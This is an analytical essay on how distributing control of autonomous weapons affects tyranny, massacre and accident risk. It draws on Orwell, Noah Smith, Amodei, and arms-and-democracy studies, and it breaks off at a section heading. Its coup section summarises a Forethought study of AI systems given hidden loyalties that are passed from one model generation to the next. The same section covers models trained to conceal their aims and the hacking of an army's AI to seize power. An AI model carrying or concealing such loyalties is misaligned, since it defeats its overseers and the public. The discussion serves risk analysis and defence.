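# Does Distributing Control of Autonomous Weapons Reduce or Raise Catastrophic Risk?

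## What autonomous weapons are and what it means to distribute control of them

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. The category includes old, simple devices such as landmines, as well as drones with cameras and target-recognition software. Because drones are cheap and computer vision has improved, many states and some non-state groups can now obtain far more capable versions. This raises the questions of who should be able to command these weapons and how many such parties there should be. Those questions are separate from whether the weapons are legal or humane.

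A few people who command enough autonomous weapons could rule by force without needing soldiers or police willing to obey them. Spreading command among many people could reduce that risk, but it creates more chances that someone will commit a massacre or that a malfunction will start an unintended war. Whether distributing control lowers or raises the total danger depends heavily on what "distributing" means, and people use the word for quite different arrangements.

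### A scale of autonomy

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, uses a similar definition. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) explains that a person activates the weapon, which then strikes when its sensors detect signals, such as heat, shape or movement, that match a "target profile", a general description of a kind of target. The user does not choose, and probably will not know, which person or vehicle will trigger the strike. The US definition, quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), also covers weapons that an operator supervises and could override, as long as they can select and engage targets without further input. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that nearly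 130 countries agreed on a definition in September 2026. However, a conference that November ended without a mandate to negotiate a treaty, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

These definitions depend on the human's role and hardly at all on technical sophistication. In *Stepping back from the brink*, the political scientist Frank Sauer (2021) breaks an attack into steps: finding the target, fixing its position, tracking it, selecting it, engaging it and assessing the effects. Machines have long performed some of the early steps. A weapon becomes autonomous when it also selects and engages the target.

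A piloted first-person-view (FPV) drone is at the bottom of the scale. It is small and cheap, and often carries an explosive. The pilot flies it by video link, picks the target and steers the drone into it. In *Defining Autonomy*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, counts three to six people for one hit, including a pilot, an operator watching sensor feeds, an engineer who prepares the payload and a commander who decides whether to strike.

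The next step up in autonomy is a drone that steers itself only in the last seconds of an attack. A person selects the target, and software then keeps the drone on course through the final dive, even if jamming cuts the radio link. Early versions of the American Switchblade 600 worked this way, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. The ICRC does not consider a weapon autonomous just because it can lock on to a pre-defined target.

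Landmines and self-targeting drone swarms both select and attack targets without a human. A landmine explodes when weight or contact triggers it, and the ICRC classes mines as "unsophisticated" autonomous weapons. At the other extreme, the drones in a self-targeting swarm search an area, share what they detect and attack without anyone approving each strike. Unlike a mine, a swarm travels to its targets and can pick out one kind of vehicle or person, and one operator can launch hundreds of weapons. Swarms are also harder to predict. The ICRC warns that complex swarms may show emergent behaviour that a commander could anticipate only as a matter of probability.

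How close anyone has come to the top of the scale is uncertain. Just Security reports that Russia's V2U drone, in use since February 2025, can apparently carry out an attack from start to finish without an operator. CSIS agrees that Russia has come closest but holds that no one has yet fielded true end-to-end autonomy on the drone itself. (Analysts also dispute whether a drone in Libya attacked people autonomously as early as 2020.)

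The hardest cases fall between human and machine selection of targets. In an example from Just Security, a commander sends a swarm against a particular tank formation that scouts saw twenty minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time it arrives. The question is whether the swarm may then search for the tanks one by one. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair of the UN expert group said in September 2026 that a group of targets counts as chosen by people only if those planning or carrying out the attack determined it themselves. A system that picks its targets from within a category falls under the definition. By that standard, people have chosen the targets if they specify that formation, but not if they specify any tank in the valley.

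Hardware doesn't determine a drone's place on the scale either. The US firm Anduril sells Altius drones that could, by some measures, run a whole mission alone, but their operators reportedly still approve each strike. Sauer points out that no one can tell from the outside how much a weapon depends on human input. A party with thousands of piloted drones could make them autonomous by changing their software, or just the orders to their operators, if the drones had suitable sensors.

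### Who might hold them

Here, a holder is any party that can decide on its own to use a stock of autonomous weapons. States are the obvious candidates. Sauer treated armed drones as a guide to how weapon autonomy would spread. According to figures he cited in 2021, thirty-eight countries had armed drones and twelve had used them in strikes. Several armed groups also had them, including Hamas, Hezbollah, the Houthis and Islamic State. The ICRC warns in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) that both states and armed groups may acquire, modify or misuse autonomous weapons aimed at people, and that criminals and terrorists might use them. The most extreme form of this distribution would be private ownership by ordinary citizens.

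Control can also be distributed inside a single state, among its commanders and military branches. The number of holders then depends on the rules of command. A country has two holders if its army and air force can each launch without asking the other, but only one if both must agree. The American services are each building their own command software, which CSIS regards as a harmful defect in wartime, though someone more worried about a coup might see some value in it.

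Companies can also have power over autonomous weapons. Software assigns targets and coordinates large numbers of drones, and CSIS notes that every drone manufacturer ships its own. CSIS's analysts want the US military to own this software, arguing that such an important capability cannot sit inside a private firm "any more than the nuclear arsenal could". A supplier that could direct the drones itself would hold control of them, while one that can only withhold its product has a veto, which is a much weaker power. Anthropic, the company behind the AI model Claude, tried to keep something like a veto in early 2026, when it rejected contract changes that removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes the Pentagon's response as "unprecedented coercive actions".

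### Spreading possession and dividing authority

These cases mix spreading possession, which increases the number of independent holders, with dividing authority, which requires several people or institutions to consent before a holder can use its weapons.

An episode from the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 illustrates divided authority. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, recount how US warships dropped depth charges near a Soviet submarine that carried a nuclear torpedo. Launching the torpedo required the consent of the captain and the political officer, and both consented. Vasili Arkhipov, the flotilla's commander, happened to be on board and talked the captain out of launching. His presence added one more person whose agreement mattered, without changing who possessed the torpedo.

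Possession can spread in two ways. If one party holds 10,000 autonomous drones, a reformer could split that arsenal among ten holders, or nine more parties could build arsenals just as large.

| Arrangement | Holders | Drones per holder | Drones in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single arsenal | 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Split arsenal | 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Added arsenals | 10 | 10,000 | 100,000 |

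Splitting one arsenal of 10,000 drones equally among ten holders seems to guard against conquest as well as adding nine more arsenals of that size. In both cases, an aggressor faces nine times its own number if the others unite against it. It would have 1,000 drones against 9,000 after the split, or 10,000 against 90,000 with the added arsenals.

The difference is large for an unarmed town. Suppose that destroying the town takes 5,000 drones. The single holder can do it alone. After a split, five holders would have to join forces. With added arsenals, any of the ten can do it alone. If each of the ten had an independent 1% chance per year of deciding to, the chance that at least one would is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%, against 1% for the single holder. By the same arithmetic, splitting makes an atrocity that needs only 1,000 drones more likely. The 1% is only illustrative, and real holders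 would react to one another. Fear of the other nine might restrain each of them enough to cancel the increase, or rivalry might make it worse.

Dividing authority would leave the first row of the table unchanged but require, say, ten officials to approve a launch. This would make a massacre harder to order, but any one of the ten could also block a legitimate defence.

### Why "diffusion" rather than "proliferation"

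Splitting control of existing weapons requires someone to give some up, and weapons seldom spread that way. Sauer prefers the term "diffusion" because "proliferation" suggests spread from one or a few sources, as with nuclear weapons, whereas autonomy spreads in all directions from many sources. It consists mainly of software, which people can copy at almost no cost or steal by hacking, and the leading innovators are technology companies and universities rather than arms manufacturers. The original owner keeps the software when someone else copies it, so diffusion tends to add new arsenals rather than divide existing ones. Diffusion also leaves governments without the small set of suppliers that nuclear controls rely on.

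Even with copied code, a force of 10,000 drones still requires factories, explosives, sensors and a way to coordinate the drones. Ukraine's battlefield software, Delta, began in 2016 as a digital map made by volunteers and grew one application at a time during the war. CSIS judges that the United States, with far more money, still lacks an equivalent. The ability to launch a few self-targeting drones may therefore spread quickly while the ability to run a very large force stays with a few holders for some time.

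### What would make the risk catastrophic

Catastrophic risk here means the chance of death on a very large scale, or of a tyranny that its subjects cannot remove. Concentration risk is the part of that risk that comes from too few people commanding decisive force. Misuse is the deliberate use of a weapon for mass killing, terror or repression. An accident is harm that no holder intended, including escalation set off by a malfunction. These categories overlap. A ruler who turns drones on demonstrators is misusing them, and if nobody is left who could stop or remove him, the case also involves concentration risk.

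Most drone attacks fall far below this threshold. An FPV drone carries a small charge to one place. Russia launched roughly 5,300 long-range Shahed-type drones in October 2025, according to CSIS, but even these did not destroy Ukraine's cities or bring down its government. Attackers who intend mass killing can also fall short of it. Hendrycks and colleagues cite Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that wanted to bring about the end of the world and killed 13 people when it released poison gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995. They judge that autonomous weapons are not necessarily a catastrophe in themselves but could lead to one.

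Labour is one limit on scale today. At three to six people per hit, 10,000 simultaneous piloted strikes would take 30,000 to 60,000 people. Full autonomy would make most of those people unnecessary, leaving production and coordination as the main limits.

Speed matters most for accidents. Hendrycks and colleagues compare automated warfare to the "Flash Crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms reacting to one another wiped out a trillion dollars of stock value in minutes. In a "flash war", automated defences would exchange attacks too quickly for people to intervene. A flash war between two small drone fleets might end once the drones were gone, but it would be far more dangerous if it drew in larger forces, especially nuclear ones.

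A permanent tyranny could be catastrophic even if it caused comparatively few deaths. Dictatorships have often fallen at moments of weakness, such as the death of the dictator, and Hendrycks and colleagues fear that AI could help a regime survive those moments.

### The two arguments

Hendrycks and colleagues take both dangers seriously, for AI in general as well as for weapons. They warn that one reckless actor can be enough to cause a disaster, and also that keeping AI in the hands of a trusted minority could entrench a totalitarian regime. Applied to autonomous weapons, the case for spreading possession runs as follows:

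1. Rulers have needed many people to carry out violence for them, and those people could refuse.
2. Autonomous weapons can do this work without them.
3. A small group that alone commands enough of these weapons could seize power and keep it, perhaps permanently.
4. Other holders with autonomous weapons of their own could deter or defeat such a group.
5. The danger these other holders remove is greater than the danger they add.

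The case against starts from what a single holder can do:

1. Each holder can attack on its own decision, so the most malicious or reckless one can bring disaster on everybody.
2. The more holders there are, the likelier it is that at least one will do so.
3. More automated forces in contact with one another create more ways for a malfunction to escalate.
4. Defences will not reliably stop the resulting attacks, and the threat of retaliation will not deter everyone.
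5. Dividing authority within a small number of holders can guard against tyranny at a lower cost.

The arguments for and against distributing control are largely compatible. One can believe both that autonomous weapons free rulers from their dependence on soldiers and that every new holder is another potential mass killer. The two sides disagree over whether armed rivals restrain one another, whether defence keeps pace with attack, and whether checks inside a state can survive a leader determined to remove them. The kind of distribution each has in mind also matters. The argument for distributing control is most attractive when an arsenal is split so that no holder has overwhelming force and the total does not grow. But diffusion mostly adds arsenals, and the argument against is strongest in that case.

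## How rulers' need for soldiers limits tyranny, and how autonomous weapons weaken that limit

Rulers have historically depended on people who could refuse to fight for them, and the case for spreading possession of autonomous weapons starts from that dependence. In October 1945, George Orwell proposed a general rule in *You and the Atom Bomb* about how weapons shape politics. He wrote that an age tends towards despotism when its dominant weapon is expensive or difficult to make, and that ordinary people have a chance when it is cheap and simple. He counted tanks, battleships and bombers as tyrannical weapons, and rifles, muskets, longbows and hand grenades as democratic ones. He allowed for exceptions, and added that a simple weapon "gives claws to the weak" only as long as nobody can counter it.

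Orwell's main evidence was the musket and the rifle. Almost any country could produce a flintlock musket, and he credited it with making the American and French revolutions possible. The later breech-loading rifle was more complex, but scores of countries could still make it and it was easy to smuggle, so Boers, Moroccans and even Tibetans could fight for their independence, sometimes successfully. After that, he thought, every advance had favoured the state over the individual. He counted five states able to wage war on a grand scale in 1939 and only three by 1945.

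Orwell complained that hardly anyone asked how difficult the atomic bomb was to make. He wrote that a bomb as cheap as a bicycle might have plunged the world back into barbarism or ended the centralised police state. Since the bomb was about as hard to build as a battleship, he expected two or three super-states to divide the world between them.

### Why a cheap drone might still favour despots

The economist Noah Smith (2014) argued in *The Robot Lords and the end of People Power* that small drones would be undemocratic weapons once they no longer needed human operators, although Orwell's rule would class them as democratic. A version of the essay on the news site Quartz, *Drones will cause an upheaval of society like we haven’t seen*, describes how noblemen who had trained all their lives dominated medieval battlefields until a farmer with a gun and two weeks' training could shoot one of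 them off his horse. Military success then depended on motivating large numbers of people, which Smith calls "People Power". Even in recent decades, guerrillas with cheap rifles could inflict enough losses to make the United States abandon a war.

Smith concedes that mass armies also built tyrannies, notably in the Soviet Union and Mao's China. But Stalin and Mao still had to win people over to hold power, and their systems eventually softened. In his account, dependence on the masses did more to shorten tyrannies than to prevent them. Once robot armies cost less than infantry at any scale, rulers whom he calls "Robot Lords" could ignore public opinion indefinitely. If robots also did most of the work, the rich would neither need nor fear the rest of the population.

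Smith's argument depends on how many people it takes to use a weapon, rather than on who can make one, as Orwell's rule does. A rifle is cheap but needs somebody to fire it, so the strength of a movement armed with rifles depends roughly on how many people will fight for it. With autonomous drones, a ruler can build a larger force with money alone. *All Non-Drone Militaries Are Obsolete* (Smith, 2026) quotes an interview in which Yaroslav Azhnyuk, the head of a Ukrainian drone company, puts the price of an FPV drone at about $500. At that price, a ruler could buy two million drones for a billion dollars. If the ruler spent the same sum on rifles, he or she would still have to find people willing to carry them. A million citizens who each bought one drone would have half as many as the ruler, and no software to coordinate them.

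In 2025, Smith declared his prediction "utterly vindicated" in Noahpinion's *The future of war is the future of society*, citing the war in Ukraine, where drones were causing most of the daily casualties. That supports the military half of his argument. The passages he reprinted from the original essay are all about the end of the infantryman, and he did not return to the other half, about the Robot Lords. Ukraine could not have tested that half, because human pilots flew the drones.

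His newer essay gives the political prediction some support. He expects war to require more capital and technical knowledge but fewer people, and a small elite can accumulate capital more easily than it can recruit an army. But he also argues that new weapons transform warfare only after societies reorganise around them. Steppe peoples had possessed bows and stirrups for about a thousand years before Genghis Khan reorganised the Mongols, who then used these weapons and stirrups to conquer much of Asia. If that is right, the political effects of drones will depend partly on institutions that do not exist yet.

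Rulers must hold territory to stay in power, and armies also still need people on the ground to do that. By May 2026 Smith thought the age of the human infantryman was "rapidly drawing to a close", but he acknowledged that nobody could yet hold territory without humans, who hide in dugouts for months at a time.

### What happens when a ruler orders troops to fire

Dependence on soldiers gives a population some leverage even in quiet times. Bradley Craycraft, a US Army major, argues in Small Wars Journal's *Algorithmic Giants, Ethical Infants* (2026) that kings who wanted mass infantry had to offer their subjects rights and a shared national identity in exchange. He worries mainly that democracies with autonomous forces will fight foreign wars too readily, since few of their own citizens will die. But the same bargain limits what a government can do at home, and in a crisis the limit works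 in a few steps:

1. A ruler facing protests or a rival orders the security forces to use violence.
2. Officers decide whether to pass the order on, and soldiers decide whether to carry it out.
3. Some of them refuse, stall, desert or change sides, while the others watch to see how many do.
4. If enough refuse, the ruler has to bargain or leave.

Bangladesh went through all of these steps in the summer of 2024. The government of Sheikh Hasina, the long-serving prime minister, responded to protests with curfews and orders to shoot anyone who broke them, according to the European Union's asylum agency, the EUAA. *Bangladesh army refused to suppress protest, sealing Hasina's fate* (Paul, Kaushik and Ghoshal, 2024) reconstructs what happened next from accounts by army officers and an Indian official. The night before Hasina fled, the army chief, General Waker-Uz-Zaman, and his generals decided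 that troops would not fire on civilians to enforce the curfew. He then told her office that his soldiers could not carry out the lockdown she wanted. On 5 August, as crowds approached her residence, she left for India in a military helicopter. Within hours, Zaman announced an interim government.

Some of the pressure on Zaman, who is related to Hasina by marriage, came from his own soldiers. A retired brigadier general told Reuters that there was "a lot of uneasiness within the troops", who were out on the streets and could see what was happening. The refusal came only after at least 241 people had died.

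A single refusal rarely stops a crackdown. In 1989, China's leaders ordered tens of thousands of soldiers into Beijing against pro-democracy demonstrators. General Xu Qinxian, commander of the 38th Group Army, refused to lead his troops there. The New York Times' *The Secret Trial of the General Who Refused to Attack Tiananmen Square* (2025) covers a leaked video of his court-martial. Xu said he wanted to avoid bloodshed and did not want to become "a sinner in history", according to Newser's *Secret Trial Video Shows General Who Balked Over Tiananmen* (2025). Other units still went in, and the massacre took place.

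In January 2026, Iran's security forces obeyed orders to crush protests "by any means necessary", according to *2026 Iran massacres*. The protests had begun over the economy on 28 December and grown into a nationwide demand for the end of the Islamic Republic. Human Rights Watch (2026) said the mass killings that began on 8 January had no precedent in the country. By 19 January the government was back in control. It put the death toll at 3,117. A UK Home Office bulletin, *IRN Country Bulletin Protests of December 2025 to January 2026*, gives estimates of 12,000 to 20,000 by mid-January and cites a human rights news agency that had confirmed 6,221 deaths by 28 January and was investigating another 17,091.

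A ruler's need for soldiers therefore gives people facing a crackdown a chance, though sometimes a poor one. Rulers have long tried to reduce that chance, for example by recruiting police from a different ethnic group than the people those police control, so that resentment makes brutality easier. *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes this practice and suggests that autonomous weapons would let a ruler get the same effect on a much larger scale.

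### Taking the soldiers away

If a ruler's forces consist of autonomous weapons that obey whoever holds the command codes, no soldier in the street has to decide whether to carry out the ruler's orders. No unit can change sides and encourage others to follow. Generals can no longer warn that their troops are uneasy, so the ruler has no reason to bargain with them.

A crackdown is much less likely to succeed when more people must agree to it. If it needs ten commanders to obey, and each has an independent 80% chance of doing so, all ten will obey only about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). If automation cuts the number of commanders to two, the figure rises to 64%. If the ruler can launch the weapons alone, only the ruler's own hesitation can prevent the crackdown. But real commanders do not decide independently. A general who expects the others to obey has more reason to obey, so the true chance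 that all ten would obey is probably higher than 11%. This tendency to follow one another also explains why armies can abandon a ruler suddenly.

Piloted drones preserve part of the check, since each strike still takes several people and any of them might refuse. But the operators can work far from the crowd, where no demonstrator can appeal to them, and a ruler can choose a few thousand loyal operators more carefully than a whole conscript army. With full autonomy, the people a ruler still depended on would include the technicians who maintain the weapons, the programmers who update them and the workers who build them. They could still stop work or sabotage the system, but they would have to act before the order to attack came, since a fleet of drones that is already armed and charged can operate with little further help.

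### How a small group could acquire an obedient force

A ruler who commands such a force would be hard to remove, but someone must first gain command of it. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a study by Forethought, a research organisation that works on the consequences of advanced AI, examines how a small group or even one person might do so. It assumes AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons design and hacking, along with robots that can fully replace soldiers. A drone needs far less capable technology to recognise a tank, so the analysis applies more to future militaries than to the forces now fighting in Ukraine.

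The most straightforward danger is AI systems that obey one leader, which Forethought calls singular loyalty. Forethought does not expect this to happen by default, because there will be pressure to make military systems follow the law. But a head of state is often the formal commander of the armed forces and can give a respectable reason for wanting the systems to obey him or her. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a military threatened by a rival power hurriedly buys robot soldiers meant to obey both the law and the head of state. Nobody specifies which takes priority when the two conflict, so in some circumstances the robots follow illegal orders. This is hard for designers to prevent, because a weapon that never questions orders will obey them in a coup, but making it question them readily may cause it to fail in a war.

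A system with a secret loyalty would appear to serve the army while serving someone else, most likely an executive at the company that developed it. Once AI systems do most of the work of building new AI systems, the executive could tell one generation to hide the loyalty in the next, and so on until the army bought the result. Forethought judged in 2025 that nobody could easily do this unnoticed with the AI of the time. Researchers had already trained models that concealed their aims, but the deception was crude. Detection methods will improve too, though an outside auditor may have weaker AI than the company it inspects.

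Forethought's remaining concern is exclusive access. A few executives or officials might control AI that is far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking and designing weapons. They could use it to create either kind of loyalty, or to take over an army's machines without any prior loyalty at all. Together these dangers produce four military routes to a coup:

| Route | Who might take it | Must the army already use autonomous weapons? |
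|---|---|---|
| Command rules that favour one leader | Head of state or senior officer | Yes |
| Hidden loyalty in the army's systems | Most likely an AI company executive | Yes |
| Hacking the army's systems | Anyone with a large lead in hacking ability | Yes |
| Secretly building a separate force | Head of state, senior officer or company executive | No |

Plotters could seize power with only part of the army. Forethought observes that past coups have succeeded with a few battalions that could keep other forces from intervening. A battalion usually has several hundred soldiers, so "a few" might mean two thousand people in an army of hundreds of thousands. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010. Mature democracies have seldom had one, because their soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be too.

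The battalions in those coups depended on everybody else standing aside. Soldiers outside a plot have to guess who will win, so plotters try to make success look inevitable. Autonomous weapons would spare plotters from having to recruit the first two thousand people, the stage when an informer is most likely to expose them. A partly automated army is therefore more exposed to a coup than one made up of loyal soldiers, but the coup could still fail because the remaining human soldiers might decide to fight. Forethought itself thinks that countermeasures, chiefly dividing control over military AI and auditing it for hidden loyalties, could reduce the risk to a very low level.

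### Too few "fingers on the button"

Dario Amodei gave a similar warning in *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026. Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, which supplies AI to US defence and intelligence agencies, and he includes AI companies among the groups that might abuse the technology. He writes that present-day autocracies need people to carry out their orders, and that people often have limits to how inhumane they will be. He imagines millions or billions of armed drones, directed by powerful AI, that could defeat any army and follow every citizen around. His main fear about such weapons is too few "fingers on the button", so that a handful of people could run a drone army without anyone else's cooperation.

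He has the same fear about democracies, even though he wants them to have these weapons for their own defence. Laws and customs discourage democratic governments from turning their armies on the public, but many of these safeguards depend on people refusing to violate them. Weapons that need hardly any operators could bypass those safeguards.

Amodei also expects AI to read enough private communication to list everyone who disagrees with a government. A regime might then seldom need to fire on a crowd, because it could find the organisers before the crowd gathered. Zaman's generals had the chance to refuse because the confrontation in Dhaka was public and involved thousands of people. A series of arrests or killings, each involving one dissident and a few machines, would give generals no comparable chance.

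The usual answer to a dangerous concentration of force is to give others force too. Amodei accepts this between countries, but he points out that it may not protect the people inside them. Several powers could each have advanced AI and be unable to overpower one another, while each could still repress its own population, which would have no such AI. He compares this to the world of Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. Orwell had sketched that world in 1945, when he predicted that states with atomic bombs would be unable to conquer one another and would continue to rule the world between them.

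This seriously weakens the argument for spreading possession, which relies on other holders to deter or defeat a tyrant. Suppose ten states have 10,000 autonomous drones each. They may deter one another from invasion, but a citizen of any of them faces 10,000 drones and owns none. Foreign holders would help only if they were willing to attack an equally well-armed government on behalf of its subjects, and governments rarely are. To protect people from their own rulers, spreading possession has to include holders inside the country, such as a regional government, a separate branch of the armed forces or the citizens themselves, and these holders could also fight a civil war.

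### Does a ruler still need legitimacy?

Soldiers may never have been the most important limit on rulers. *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* argues that a state's ability to produce weapons may stop depending on its popularity, and that robot soldiers may follow orders that human ones would balk at. In a long dispute in the comments, the main critic replied that the difficulty of occupation, rather than of winning battles, now holds conquerors back. They must convince the population that their government is legitimate, or guerrillas and uncooperative workers will deny them most of the wealth of a modern economy. Protesters can create the same problem for a ruler at home by making the country ungovernable, and robots are no better than riflemen at persuading people to cooperate.

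Defenders of the post answered that rulers need cooperation only because they need people's work. If robots can dig the ore, build more robots and guard the mine, a ruler no longer has to care what the miners think. The critic replied that no practical number of robots could protect a mine from a truly hostile population unless the ruler was prepared to kill or displace everyone nearby. Another reader suggested that this willingness was the main point of disagreement.

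This exception greatly weakens the argument. Soldiers are more likely to refuse orders for mass killing or expulsion than most other orders, so a ruler who has replaced them with autonomous weapons is freer to choose either. Amodei and Smith are worried about this kind of ruler.

A regime can also keep power without either winning people's consent or killing them all. Iran's government regained control within two weeks, though even 20,000 deaths would be only about one in 4,500 of the country's roughly 90 million people. It did not regain consent, and protests resumed in western Iran on 16 February and in the universities five days later. Terror can apparently keep a regime in power for a time without making it legitimate, and autonomous weapons would let the regime extend that time without wondering whether its troops would fire next time.

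Some commenters objected that modern wars no longer aim at occupation, and that a state may be satisfied with destroying its enemy's factories and air defences and then withdrawing. That may well be true of wars between states, but a government fighting its own population is already in the country and needs it to keep functioning.

The legitimacy objection is strongest where the economy still depends on people. A ruler with a million drones may still need engineers to run the power stations, and those engineers can demand something in return. Forethought warns that strikes could also lose their force if AI replaced workers generally. But AI might well replace soldiers before it replaces workers in mines, farms and power stations. In the meantime, a government could be safe from mutiny but not from a general strike, so its subjects would have some protection, though less than they have now.

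Dictatorships also have weaknesses that have little to do with soldiers. One commenter pointed out that highly centralised governments punish dissent until their leaders hear only flattery, that they have to delegate power to subordinates who may become rivals, and that every leader eventually dies. AI might delay these problems without removing them, which offers some hope that a robot-enforced tyranny would not be permanent. Whether it is permanent matters a great deal for catastrophic risk, but the commenter conceded that short-lived regimes killed enormous numbers of people in the twentieth century.

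### When obedience is an advantage

Soldiers can disobey cruel orders, but they can also loot, rape and take revenge without being ordered to. Machines feel no anger or fatigue, and every machine at the front can spare a soldier. For reasons like these, some people think autonomous weapons will probably do more good than harm. They may still think the real concern is who controls the weapons in a domestic power struggle, and that this is more neglected than accidents or the morality of letting machines kill.

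On this view, autonomous weapons might not strengthen rulers very much. A gun crew can leave its gun to guard the palace gates against a crowd, but an automated air-defence system cannot. An army that automates to fight other armies could therefore have fewer people to protect the regime. Rebels can also obtain drones. Rebel victories are not always good, since some replace a bad government with a worse one or with none. The people who carried out the largest state massacres of the last century seldom refused, so using machines instead might have changed little.

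The palace-gates argument holds only for specialised weapons. A swarm that can search an area for one kind of person, for example, is well suited to use against a crowd. Past massacres are weak evidence about the cases in which soldiers' refusal did matter. Leaders in Sudan and Bolivia fell in 2019 after their armed forces abandoned them, as did Sheikh Hasina in Bangladesh in 2024. The favourable view of autonomous weapons could still be right about most wars and most countries. But even if these weapons made the average war less brutal, they could also add a small chance of a tyranny that nobody could end, which a count of lives saved in ordinary wars would leave out.

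### Mass infantry or a skilled middle class

Smith, Craycraft and *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* all assume that cheap weapons gave ordinary people political power by making them militarily important. The historical timing fits this premise badly. One commenter noted that longbowmen, pikemen and gunpowder were challenging mounted knights by about 1200 and had ended their dominance by about 1500. The American Revolution came more than 270 years later. Craycraft opens with the English longbowmen who destroyed the French cavalry at Agincourt in 1415, but England remained a monarchy with a powerful aristocracy for centuries afterwards.

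Another commenter reversed the premise, arguing that an army of untrained peasants has little bargaining power because a ruler can easily replace any of them. In this account, liberty arises when the most effective soldiers form a well-trained class that is too large for a ruler to bribe individually and has enough money and education to organise. The main example is Athens, whose heavy infantry also made up its voting public. A third commenter pointed to the Athenian navy, which depended on skilled rowers from the middle and lower classes and so gave the city a reason to include poorer men.

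Together, these accounts imply that people have leverage over a ruler when the ruler needs many of them and cannot easily replace them. Conscripts are numerous but replaceable, which may be why both dictators and democracies have raised huge conscript armies. Knights were hard to replace but few, so power stayed within a small elite. Examples from Athens and Agincourt cannot settle how much weapons contributed compared with trade, taxation or ideas. Statistical evidence across many countries is a better test.

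The commenter who favoured the skilled-class theory thought the future would depend on whether the dominant military unit was a young engineer with an FPV drone or an AI executive with a multibillion-dollar model. In the first case, a state would have to keep a large class of capable young people on its side. In the second, it might need only a few hundred powerful people in technology and some thousands or tens of thousands of exceptional specialists. Drone crews in Ukraine seem closer to the first case, since flying, repairing and adapting the aircraft takes skill and initiative. Software that can find and attack targets without a pilot makes many of those crews unnecessary, which removes the leverage their skills would have given them.

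## What the spread of firearms did to rulers and to violence

Firearms provide the longest record of a weapon spreading to many people. Orwell's rule implies that cheap, simple guns should strengthen ordinary people against their rulers. The Small Arms Survey, a research organisation in Geneva, reported in *Global Firearms Holdings* that civilians held 857 million of the world's roughly one billion firearms in 2017, more than five times as many as armies (133 million) and police forces (23 million) combined. The Survey had put the civilian total at 650 million in 2006.

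These numbers are a poor measure of power, because a duck-hunting shotgun counts the same as a machine gun and tanks are not counted. Americans own close to half of the civilian total. Other evidence is needed to establish whether widely held arms restrained rulers and how they affected the number of people killed.

### What rulers gained from better weapons

A state can buy weapons that its citizens cannot, and Hariri and Wingender (2023), in *Jumping the Gun*, tested how this affects the chances of democracy. They recorded when every independent country between 1820 and 2010 adopted each of 29 military technologies, including the breech-loading rifle, the machine gun and the combat helicopter, and compared these dates with changes in how those countries were governed. In any given year, autocracies with the most advanced arms were about 1.3 percentage points less likely to become democratic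 than those with the least advanced, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Modern arms technologies help autocratic rulers stay in power*. *Democratisation Becomes Less Likely When Arms Technology Surpasses Economic Development*, by Hariri and Wingender, puts the difference at 14 percentage points over ten years.

Weapons reached poor countries much faster than prosperity did. In 2010 the poorest countries had lower incomes per head than the richest had in 1820, yet on average they had adopted as many of 29 military technologies as the rich countries had in the 1960s. Small arms stayed cheap. The US government pays only about two and a half times as much for an assault rifle as it paid for a flintlock in the early nineteenth century. Hariri and Wingender argue that European rulers once had to offer their subjects representation in return for taxes and military service. A modern autocrat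 with imported weapons needs less money and fewer loyal men, so he has less reason to bargain with his subjects.

A strong dictatorship might buy better weapons and also survive for unrelated reasons, such as oil revenue or an efficient secret police. To get around this problem, Hariri and Wingender predicted each country's level of arms from what other countries had adopted, giving more weight to nearby ones. This prediction, which economists call an instrument, should be unrelated to a ruler's own strength because a ruler cannot choose what the surrounding countries buy. The method fails if nearby countries' weapons affect democracy in some other way, for instance because well-armed regions also trade more or fight more wars. Hariri and Wingender found no significant link between the instrument and income, trade, wars or lesser military disputes.

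Sen, Maitra and Cameron (2023), in *A Comment on Jumping The Gun*, repeated the analysis with the original data. They gave older technologies less weight, then left out one country, decade or region at a time. The estimates barely changed, although some became less statistically significant under the new weights. They also shuffled the instrument's values at random a thousand times. At most 21 of those shuffles produced links with income, trade and conflict as strong as the real ones, which suggests that the instrument is related to those things after all. Sen and colleagues were cautious about this result because, to save computing time, they had shuffled the finished instrument instead of rebuilding it on every run. The association between advanced arms and lasting autocracy therefore looks solid, but it is less certain that the arms make autocracies last.

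Hariri and Wingender (2025), in *A new data set on arms technology adoption 1816-2023*, divided autocracies into a better-armed and a worse-armed half, after allowing for income and lasting differences between regimes. In the worse-armed half, the start of a resistance movement raised the chance of democratisation by 15 percentage points a year later, and the chance stayed higher for several more years. In the better-armed half, the effect was small in the first year and roughly zero after that. This comparison does not use the instrumental variable, so the difference may be partly because better-armed regimes were already stronger.

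Advanced arms were also associated with fewer regime changes of every other kind except military coups. Better equipment makes it easier for officers to seize power, but it may also keep them content. Better equipment probably also helps rulers survive their own mistakes. In more than two-thirds of democratisations since 1800, incumbents seem to have lost control through mistakes while trying to prevent democracy.

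Rulers were also reducing their need for soldiers long before drones existed. Among states that spent the same amount on their armed forces, those with better weapons had smaller armies.

### Arming against neighbours

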